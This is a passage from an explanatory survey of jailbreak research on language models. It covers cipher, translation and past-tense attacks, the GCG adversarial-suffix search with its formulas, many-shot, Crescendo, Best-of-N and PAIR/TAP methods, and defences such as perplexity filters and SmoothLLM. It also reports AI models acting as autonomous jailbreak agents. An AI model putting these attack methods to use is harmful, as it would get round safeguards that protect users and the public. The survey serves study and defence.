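*Jailbroken* uses the Base64 results to argue for safety-capability parity, the principle that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't read Base64, for example, can't tell a harmful encoded request from a harmless one.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open safeguard classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests in a range of encodings. On genuine ciphers, neither blocked more than two of the 100 requests. They also describe 2026 work by Fairoze and colleagues, which starts from an impossibility result that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in every case. Fairoze and colleagues built prompts that a limited filter could not decode but the model behind it could, and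 these got past four production systems and 14 open classifiers. The impossibility result concerns the worst case, so a fast filter may still stop most of the harmful prompts people actually send.

A classifier can also pass a harmful request when its internal activity contains information about the harm. Zhang and colleagues inserted invisible characters between the letters of requests and could still detect the harmful content in the internal activity of two classifiers. The classifiers passed 8 and 7 requests per 100 in which that content was detectable. The measurement cannot prove, however, that the classifiers could have used this information for their verdicts.

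### Low-resource languages

Translation tests mismatched generalisation in a more ordinary setting, since millions of people write in languages that rarely appear in safety data. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 without any other jailbreak technique, and translated the replies back. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but to 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, it gave a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages (those with little text available for training). That fell to 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of text and 11% for four with a lot, including Chinese and Italian.

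One would expect this pattern if refusals spread to languages close to those in the safety data and weakened in more distant ones. The attack is limited in the most distant languages, because the model must also understand the request. Two-thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong were unclear, and it sometimes mistook a request about a computer script for one about a script for a play. Yong and his colleagues admit that they showed how the attack works but not why, since OpenAI hadn't disclosed GPT-4's training data. Safety research does focus heavily on English. Yong and Kreutzer (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on language-model safety and found that even other major languages got little attention.

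The paper also shows that a known gap can close quickly. On the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Base64 worked on 0.19% of requests, down from 34% in *Jailbroken*, and prefix injection worked on 2.5%, down from 22%. The two papers used different prompts, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the drops are large enough to suggest that OpenAI had trained against both attacks.

The language gap has also closed for most leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reran an earlier multilingual test on 13 newer models, which gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages. The gap was 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small Llama 3.1. The paper's main experiment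 used elaborate jailbreak prompts in English and Korean, and the Korean versions drew less harmful answers on average.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) reports a similar result for Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, using 47 requests that passed a translation quality check. Only one of seven models, DeepSeek-V3, gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time. In 2023, GPT-3.5 had given harmful answers to 83% of requests in Kiswahili. Jailbreaks spread over several turns still worked well, but they were generally at least as effective in English, so language wasn't the main weakness there.

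The gap hasn't closed everywhere. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested 18 languages and found a sharp drop in safety between better- and worse-resourced ones. They tested mixed languages and text in a different script as well as plain translation, which may explain why their findings are less reassuring than an average over translated requests.

### The past tense

Past-tense English is common and easy to read, so it is a more surprising gap than Zulu. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-3.5 to turn each of 100 harmful requests into a question about the past. For the cooking assistant, a request for a minestrone recipe would become a question about how people used to make minestrone. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

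Rewording harmful requests in the past tense raised the jailbreak success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, with GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama 3 70B, a stricter judge, the rate after rewording was 65%. Repeated attempts account for part of the increase, but a single rewording succeeded 57% of the time. The rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B. Questions about the future were less effective, reaching 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude, so changing the tense alone was not enough.

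Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired with refusals, and tested it on the other 50. When these examples made up 2% of the training mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and at 5% it fell to zero. The gap was therefore easy to close once someone had found it, but the model also refused more borderline requests that were harmless. The refusal rate on these rose from 3% to 6% with the 2% mix and to 22% with the 5% mix.

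Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages because a model represents the same idea similarly in each, but may not carry over to the past tense because past and present need distinct representations. They did not test this. Alternatively, the models may have learned too broadly that questions about the past are harmless. Questions about history usually are, and a model that refused them all would be useless to historians.

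The results for OpenAI's o1 models fit this second explanation. Past-tense questions succeeded on 78% of requests with the early version, o1-preview, and 84% with the smaller o1-mini, although many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much. In the successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning often included a warning that the request might be harmful, but the model still answered because the question was historical. This differs from the failure on encoded strings, where the model doesn't detect the harm.

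### What the account leaves unexplained

Mismatched generalisation is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because it doesn't specify how unfamiliar an input must be before refusals fail. Few people would have guessed that GPT-4 would still refuse requests translated into Italian, but that GPT-4o's refusals would fail when requests were put in the past tense. The Berkeley researchers did use the two causes to invent attacks that worked, which counts in favour of the explanation, but several of their other attacks achieved little.

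Yuan and colleagues found a case that doesn't fit either cause neatly. In SelfCipher, they told the model to communicate in "Cipher Code", but the request, the harmful examples and the answers were all in plain language. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 70.9% of English-language questions about crime, nearly as often as with the Caesar cipher. The rate was 1% when they gave the same kind of examples without mentioning ciphers. Since the text wasn't encoded, a lack of safety training on the encoding can't explain the failure. Whatever caused it may also explain some of the success of real ciphers.

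Adversarial suffixes are even harder to explain by competing instructions or unfamiliar input. The attacker leaves the forbidden request in plain English, where safety training should cover it, and adds a string that may look like nonsense to a person. The string contains no readable instruction that could compete with the refusal. Unfamiliarity alone can't be enough either, because an attacker has to search for a string that works. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third cause for such attacks, lack of robustness: even within the kinds of harmful request that safety training covers, some regions have too few examples to make refusals hold when someone deliberately disturbs the input. This identifies where the weakness is, but doesn't explain why one string works and another doesn't.

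## How do adversarial suffixes work?

An adversarial suffix is a string, often about 20 tokens long, that an attacker adds to a forbidden request. A program finds it by changing one token at a time and keeping the changes that make the model more likely to comply. Researchers first got this to work reliably on chat models in July 2023, after ten years of similar attacks on other neural networks.

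### From pictures to text

In 2013 researchers reported that they could make an image classifier, a network that labels pictures, give the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. This was puzzling because the same networks did well on new pictures. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) suggests that pictures that fool the network are so rare that they almost never appear in a test set, but that nearly every ordinary picture has one close to it.

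Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that they exist because networks behave mostly linearly. Tiny changes to thousands of pixels can have a large total effect if they all push the output in the same direction. The same argument helped explain why an example made for one network often fools another. An attacker finds the right changes by computing a gradient over the pixels.

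This method doesn't carry over directly to text, because a program can make a pixel 1% brighter but can only replace a token with a different token. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) therefore used the gradient to estimate which replacements would help. They used this method to look for universal triggers, short strings that produce a chosen output when added to any text. Adding three unrelated words to the start of film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%. A trigger they found on a small version of the language model GPT-2 also worked on a version three times its size. *AutoPrompt* (2020) describes a similar search for prompts that draw out knowledge from a language model.

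### Why early failures proved little

When chat models arrived, nobody knew whether their training also protected them against optimised inputs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, ran two existing text attacks on Vicuna, an open model that had learned to refuse requests by imitating ChatGPT's answers. Each attack could change up to 30 tokens to make the model output certain offensive words. The stronger attack succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 61% on a chat model without such training.

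The attacks may have failed on Vicuna because the model was robust or because the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers tested the attacks on problems known to have solutions. They searched by brute force for short strings that made GPT-2 output an unlikely word, then checked whether the attacks could find any string with the same effect. The stronger attack solved 11% of these problems, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

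Some chat models convert a picture into vectors like those they use for tokens, so an attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels and adjust them. This attack succeeded every time on the three models that Carlini and colleagues tried. They conjectured that a better search over text would break text-only models too. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues later extended the attack in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025), optimising a single image that worked across many harmful requests, up to 93% of the time on some models.

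### What Greedy Coordinate Gradient optimises

Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, introduced the better search a month after the conjecture, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They called it Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer with a particular opening, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for minestrone". As with prefix injection, an answer that opens this way will probably continue with the recipe. An attacker could instead look for a suffix that produces one particular minestrone recipe, but many recipes would be acceptable, and the suffix would be useless for ramen. The target opening repeats the request because a suffix that only had to raise the probability of "Sure" might do so by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

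For a request $x$, a suffix $s$ and a target opening $y^\star$ of $H$ tokens, the search tries to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p_\theta(y^\star \mid x, s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log p_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, s, y^\star_{<t})$$

The loss is zero when the opening is certain and grows as the opening becomes less probable. It is about 0.1 at a probability of 90% and about 13.8 at one in a million. The loss depends only on the opening, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer will contain a recipe, or that the recipe will be good.

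### How the search finds a suffix

Vicuna and Llama 2 have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. A 20-token suffix therefore has $32{,}000^{20}$ possible versions, or about $10^{90}$, which is too many for any program to try. There are about 640,000 ways to change just one token in an existing suffix, and testing each one requires running the model.

The gradient narrows these down. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. If $e_{s_i}$ is the embedding of the current token at position $i$, and $e_v$ is that of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by roughly

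$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_v - e_{s_i})^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_{s_i}}\mathcal{L}$$

One gradient computation estimates how every possible token swap at every position in the suffix would change the loss. The estimate is often wrong, because it is accurate only for small changes and swapping a token is a large one, so GCG uses it only to choose which swaps to test. It takes the 256 most promising tokens at each of 20 positions, picks 512 of the resulting 5,120 swaps at random, and runs the model on each to measure the true loss. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and repeats the procedure, typically 500 times.

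Almost all of GCG's method was already in AutoPrompt. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position at each step and considers swaps only there, while GCG considers swaps at all 20 positions. Zou and colleagues compared the two with the same number of model runs per step. GCG made Vicuna output an exact harmful sentence 88% of the time, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

The search for a suffix takes a lot of computation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimate that GCG uses 513,000 model runs and 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks in computer vision.

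### One suffix for many requests and models

To make a suffix universal, GCG adds up the losses for many requests $x_j$, each with its own target opening $y^\star_j$, and for several models $m$:

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{m}\sum_{j} -\log p_{m}\big(y^\star_j \mid x_j, s\big)$$

For the cooking assistant, the requests might be for minestrone, ramen and borscht, all followed by the same suffix. The search now favours swaps that help with all of them. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

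"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" tested GCG on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests created for the paper, and counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. On Vicuna, a suffix made with 25 requests also worked on 98% of 100 new ones. On Llama 2, which had much more thorough safety training, such a suffix worked on 84%. Suffixes made for one request at a time worked on only 56% of requests to Llama 2, so making the attack universal did not seem to weaken it.

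The researchers then took suffixes made on Vicuna and a similar open model, Guanaco, and tried them on commercial models, with 388 requests each.

| Model | Plain request | Better of two suffixes made on Vicuna | Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
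| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

In the last column, the attacker gets four tries at each request, one with each of the three suffixes and one with all three joined together. The PaLM 2 figures are also generous, because the researchers checked eight answers from that model and counted a success if any was harmful.

The suffixes may have transferred so well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made the two models alike. Claude 2 complied with only about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface stopped some prompts before they reached the model. They still got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by first playing a word game that renamed the key terms, then adding a suffix.

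After roughly the first half of the search run, the suffixes became too specific to the models used in the search. They kept improving on those models but began to do worse on others.

### Does transfer hold up?

These results suggested that anyone with a small open model could produce attacks on closed ones. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models. They repeated the search three times for each of the three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate over the plain request. They used Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier, to classify the answers.

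The suffixes worked on a few models, including Guanaco. But the average increase in success rate was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, whose developers had trained them on preferences between answers. Suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 didn't work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or the other way round. Even attacking the larger model directly raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

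Meade and colleagues disagree with Zou and colleagues less than their paper's title suggests. GCG results vary a lot from one run to the next, and Zou and colleagues reported the better of two suffixes, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three. Meade and colleagues accept that transferable suffixes for well-trained models may exist, but argue that GCG doesn't find them reliably.

A suffix's success also depends heavily on the target model. According to *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024), a suffix developed on Vicuna worked on 87% of new requests to Mistral. But Mistral's developers had used no safety data, and the test counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

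Models trained to refuse using only example answers were much easier to attack than models with preference training, even though some models in the first group refused nearly every plain harmful request. A model's refusal rate on plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist an optimised attack.

### Why a string of nonsense can work

Some suffixes contain partly readable instructions, though others do not. Zou and colleagues noticed one that included an instruction about how to begin the answer, even though the search had started from a row of punctuation marks. This instruction resembles prefix injection, so competing objectives may explain part of the suffix's effect.

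Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how suffixes work inside the models. They made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, optimising each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best on 20 to 60%. Suffixes therefore vary widely in universality, and one can work on many requests even when it was optimised for only one.

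Ben-Tov and colleagues explain adversarial suffixes in terms of attention, the mechanism through which a language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after each user message to mark where the model's answer begins. The suffix comes just before these tokens. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens, nearly all of the 1,000 previously successful jailbreaks they tested failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on the answer itself stopped only some of them.

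To test whether the block worked only by preventing the agreeable opening, the researchers prefilled the answer with that opening and blocked the attention again. For most suffixes, over 60% of the jailbreaks still failed, so the suffix does more than produce the first few words. The researchers also copied the attention output at the fixed tokens from a successful jailbreak into a failed one with the same request, and in most cases the failed one then succeeded.

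To measure the suffix's influence, they took the total attention output $Y$ at the last fixed token and the part of it that comes from the suffix, $Y_{\text{suffix}}$, and computed

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{\langle Y_{\text{suffix}},\, Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so a higher score for the suffix leaves less for everything else. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, such as formatting rules or handwritten instructions to agree, and the contribution of the harmful request almost disappeared. The model therefore starts its answer with little information from the request that could lead to a refusal. It can still draw on the request while writing the rest, which would explain why the answer is on topic.

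Suffixes with higher scores also worked on more requests. The correlation was moderate, at 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, but two experiments suggest the link is causal. When the researchers changed the GCG loss to reward this kind of attention, the average suffix's success rate rose from 11% to 21% of requests on Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B. When they weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the fixed tokens, the success rate of a set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. The models' scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two points or less.

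This is the best account so far of why one string works better than another, but the evidence comes from three fairly small models and one type of attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues don't explain why particular tokens attract so much attention, or how their finding relates to the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's activity that tracks whether it refuses.

### Screening out gibberish

Since GCG suffixes look so strange, an obvious defence is to block strange text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

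$$\log \text{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Jain and colleagues blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than any plain request in AdvBench. This filter stopped every GCG prompt on four models and 99% on a fifth, but it also blocked about 6% of ordinary prompts. A stricter version, which checked ten tokens at a time, blocked 9%. Jain and colleagues considered that too many to reject outright and suggested checking flagged prompts further instead.

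They then tried an adaptive attack, which added a penalty for high perplexity to the GCG loss. With a modest penalty, nearly all the suffixes passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one. With a larger penalty, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. Ten-token suffixes did better than 20-token ones, succeeding 52% of the time without a filter, and about a third of them passed the stricter filter. Attackers of image classifiers had broken one detector after another by optimising against the classifier and the detector together, but GCG had trouble doing the same against a language model and a perplexity filter.

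AutoDAN, which Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, starts with jailbreak prompts that people have written. It improves them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in each round and produces new variations of them. The results still read like ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter has little to detect. AutoDAN's success shows that the filter had been blocking unreadable text, a side effect of one search method, without testing whether a request was harmful.

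### Breaking the string

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) exploited a different weakness of adversarial suffixes. GCG chooses every token for its exact effect, so a few typos can stop a suffix from working. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could bring the attack's success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of each incoming prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It checks which answers are harmful, takes a majority vote, and returns one of the answers from the winning side. If each altered copy has a probability $\alpha$ of getting a safe answer, then with $N$ copies the probability of a safe result is

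$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and an $\alpha$ of 0.8, this comes to 99.4%. The defense requires ten runs of the model for every message, and it makes answers to ordinary users somewhat worse because their prompts also get typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes changes that keep a prompt's meaning, and reports a better balance between safety and answer quality.

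The formula helps only if $\alpha$ is high, meaning that typos usually stop the attack. That is a reasonable assumption for GCG suffixes, but a model can usually still follow a roleplay prompt with a few misspelled words. In tests by Shen and colleagues, typos even made an old jailbreak prompt more successful. But Robey and colleagues also reported lower success rates for some readable attacks, including one in which a language model writes the prompts.

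### Suffixes in 2026

GCG and similar attacks are still standard tools for testing open models, but a single success rate can be misleading. Park and colleagues made jailbreaks for seven open models and then changed only the system prompt, giving the model a personality unrelated to safety. The success rate of an attack that uses token probabilities instead of gradients rose from 2% to 58% on Llama 2 7B. AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded with any of these system prompts.

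None of this work tests GCG suffixes against the leading models of 2026. The original strings have probably stopped working, since Zou and colleagues disclosed their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing and expected the strings to stop working. An attacker targeting a closed model has to use suffixes that transfer from other models or learn from the target's responses. CNAS reports that in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack that learns from the target's responses and became the strongest method available.

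Transfer also still works, according to Matt Fredrikson, one of GCG's inventors, who now runs the security company Gray Swan AI. The summary of his September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, mentions jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It names no models and gives no success rates, so it may refer to the 2023 results and is weak evidence about current models.

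Developers now run large, similar searches on their own models. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI combined optimisation-based search with reinforcement learning to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. In 2024, Meade and colleagues limited each of their searches to 24 hours.

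## Why do long prompts, long conversations and repeated attempts succeed?

An attacker with only black-box access, who can't read the model's gradients, can still put hundreds of examples in one prompt, move a long conversation slowly towards the forbidden topic, or send thousands of slightly different copies of one request. Some of these methods have beaten defences that stopped adversarial suffixes.

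### Hundreds of invented examples

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated word, a large enough model will usually translate that word. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), GPT-3 was the first model to show this ability.

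Many-shot jailbreaking uses examples in the prompt to counter the model's safety training. The attacker writes a long, invented conversation in which the assistant complies with many forbidden requests, then adds the real request at the end. For the cooking assistant, the prompt might contain 200 requests for different soups, each followed by a recipe, and then a request for minestrone. After 200 recipes, another recipe is a more probable continuation than a refusal.

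The attack needs a long prompt, and during 2023 the longest prompt a model could take grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. They generated the examples with a model that had learned to follow instructions but had not learned to refuse. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. In a comparison of five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, about 128 examples were enough to make all of them give malicious answers to questions about their personality.

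Examples from a range of other topics worked about as well as examples on the topic of the real request, but examples from a single other topic failed. An attacker who knows nothing about a forbidden field could therefore still use the method, and one long, varied prompt might work as a universal jailbreak.

### What safety training did to the curve

Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful answers. This shows whether an attack is getting stronger even when it still almost always fails. With $n$ examples in the prompt, the average followed a power law:

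$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Lower values mean that the harmful answer is more probable. $C$ sets the curve's starting height, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as the attacker adds examples, and $K$ is its floor. In-context learning on harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, followed curves of the same shape. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanism. If so, removing that mechanism could damage a skill that users want.

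Safety training raised $C$ but did not reduce $\alpha$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $K$ is 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 8. The probability of the harmful answer is then about 0.03% with one example and about 37% with 64. If more safety training doubles $C$ to 16, the probability with one example falls to about one in nine million, but the attacker can get back to 37% by using 256 examples instead of 64.

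Training aimed at this attack had the same limitation. The researchers trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten examples and tested them with up to 30. The curve started higher but fell about as fast as before. The claim that hundreds of examples would still break such a model is an extrapolation, but the curve showed no sign of flattening.

A higher starting point can be enough if the provider limits the length of prompts, although users then can't submit long documents. Adding a written warning before and after the prompt cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%, but the researchers did not test how it affected ordinary use.

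Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so they needed fewer of them. The effect of adding examples is less clear in small models. *PANDAS* (2025) reports that extra examples did not consistently raise the success rate on open models with about 8 billion parameters, perhaps because these models make poorer use of long prompts. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* found the power law on a model of that size, Llama 3.1 8B, but it measured the probability of harmful answers, which can rise steadily without the success rate rising at every step.

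### Conversations that escalate

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker invents the assistant's earlier answers, which usually requires access to the model through a programming interface. In an ordinary chat window, the attacker can get the model to write them instead. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) presents a version of this called Crescendo. The attacker starts with a harmless question near the forbidden topic, then in each later message refers to the model's last answer and asks for slightly more. A user of the cooking assistant might ask about the history of farmhouse food in Tuscany, then about one of the dishes in the answer, and then how people made it. The user never has to write the word "soup", so a filter that checks only the user's messages has little to block.

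An experiment on Llama 2 70B shows how much the earlier turns matter. The researchers tried to get the model to write a paragraph containing a certain swear word. They asked about the history of English profanity, then about that word, and finally requested a paragraph using "it". They measured success by comparing the probability that the answer would begin with "Sure" with the probability that it would begin with "I", as this model's refusals usually did. The final request succeeded 99.9% of the time after both questions, but only 17.3% of the time without the first. When the user named the word instead of writing "it", the rate fell below 1%, even with the full conversation.

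The model complied when the forbidden word was in its own earlier text and refused when it was in the user's request. This is one example on one model, but it fits the strong effect of commitment that Meincke and colleagues found in their persuasion experiments.

Russinovich and colleagues automated the method by having GPT-4 write each message. When the target refused, the program deleted the refused message from the conversation and tried another wording. On 50 tasks from AdvBench, 56% of runs succeeded against GPT-4 and 83% against Gemini Pro. With ten runs per task, at least one succeeded on 49 of the tasks with GPT-4 and on all 50 with Gemini Pro. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and the researchers checked only the highest-scoring ones by hand. Crescendo has since become a common test of how models handle long conversations. *PsychoPass* (2026), for example, uses a version with at most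 eight turns.

### Human testers over several turns

Developers had mostly tested their defences against automated attacks that send a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) checked whether the results would hold against people. They hired experienced testers to attack four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence, through a chat interface. Two of the defences, RR and Cygnet, disrupt the model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model to stay safe despite disturbances to its internal activity, and DeRTa trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

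The testers tried 240 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Up to three people worked separately on each request, for up to 30 minutes each.

| Defence | Best automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The automated figures for Cygnet come from its developers' own tests, which may have used a different system prompt. For the other three defences, the automated attacks included GCG with full access to the weights, but the testers still did better without that access. Their successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

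The study replaced programs with people and single messages with conversations at the same time. About 92% of the successful attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, but the researchers did not test the same people with only one message. People also cost far more than programs, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result. Li and colleagues suggest that the defences failed partly because developers usually train refusals on short, single-turn conversations, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation.

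### The same request, thousands of times

Best-of-N jailbreaking uses a program to send random variations of a forbidden request, so it needs neither a conversation nor a skilled attacker. The program scrambles some of the request's letters, changes capitals at random and alters a few characters. If the model refuses, the program makes new random changes to the original request and tries again, until it gets a harmful answer or reaches a limit of $N$ attempts. SmoothLLM uses much the same typos as a defence.

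Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this on 159 HarmBench requests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when given each one once, unchanged. The attack succeeded on 41% of them with up to 100 attempts per request, and on 78% with up to 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% with 10,000 attempts, and on half with a limit of 100, which cost $9 to run. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand, but they counted answers that gave only part of the forbidden information as successes.

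The method also worked on RR and Cygnet, with success rates of 52% and 67%. These are close to the human testers' 52% and 70%, although the two studies used different sets of requests. A program that could send thousands of single messages therefore got past these defences about as often as people did in long conversations.

The random changes mattered, because sending 500 altered versions of a request worked much more often than sending the unchanged request 500 times. The researchers found no pattern that separated successful versions from failed ones. When they sent the successful versions again, only 15% worked on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These versions made a harmful answer considerably more likely, but a refusal was often still more likely than a harmful answer.

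A long prompt can also reduce the number of attempts an attack needs. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a prefix of 100 many-shot examples worked on 6.3% of requests by itself. Combining it with Best-of-N cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

### Attackers that are language models

Unlike Best-of-N, PAIR uses refusals to revise its prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, in which a second language model writes the prompts. This attacking model proposes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker gets the prompt, answer and score and writes a new prompt. For example, it might first ask the cooking assistant for minestrone on behalf of a cookery teacher and, after a refusal, rewrite the request as a scene from a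 play.

PAIR got harmful answers to 48 of 100 requests on GPT-4, 73 on Gemini Pro and 88 on Vicuna, but only 4 on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2. It used at most 90 queries per request, whereas GCG used about 256,000. Repetition may still explain much of PAIR's success, because Chao and colleagues got good results by running 30 separate conversations with only three attempts in each.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, improved PAIR by having the attacker write several variations at each step and having another model discard the unpromising ones before any reach the target. Their method, TAP, succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 29 queries, compared with 60% and 38 queries for PAIR. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP's success rate fell from 84% to 48% when it didn't generate variations. It needed nearly twice as many queries when it kept the variations but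 didn't discard any.

PAIR and TAP rely on a fixed procedure around the attacking model. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) removed most of that procedure in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. They gave four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, only a system prompt with instructions, and let them plan and hold their own conversations with nine target models. They report an overall success rate of 97.14% on 70 harmful requests. That is 68 out of 70, so it may be the share of requests on which at least one pair of attacker and target produced a jailbreak, rather than a typical attacker's success rate.

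Developers can also train a model to attack other models. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes "investigator agents" trained by reinforcement learning to find inputs that produce a chosen behaviour. Even investigators with 1 billion parameters could jailbreak much larger models. The attacker doesn't have to be as capable as its target, so repeating these attacks takes little compute.

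### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

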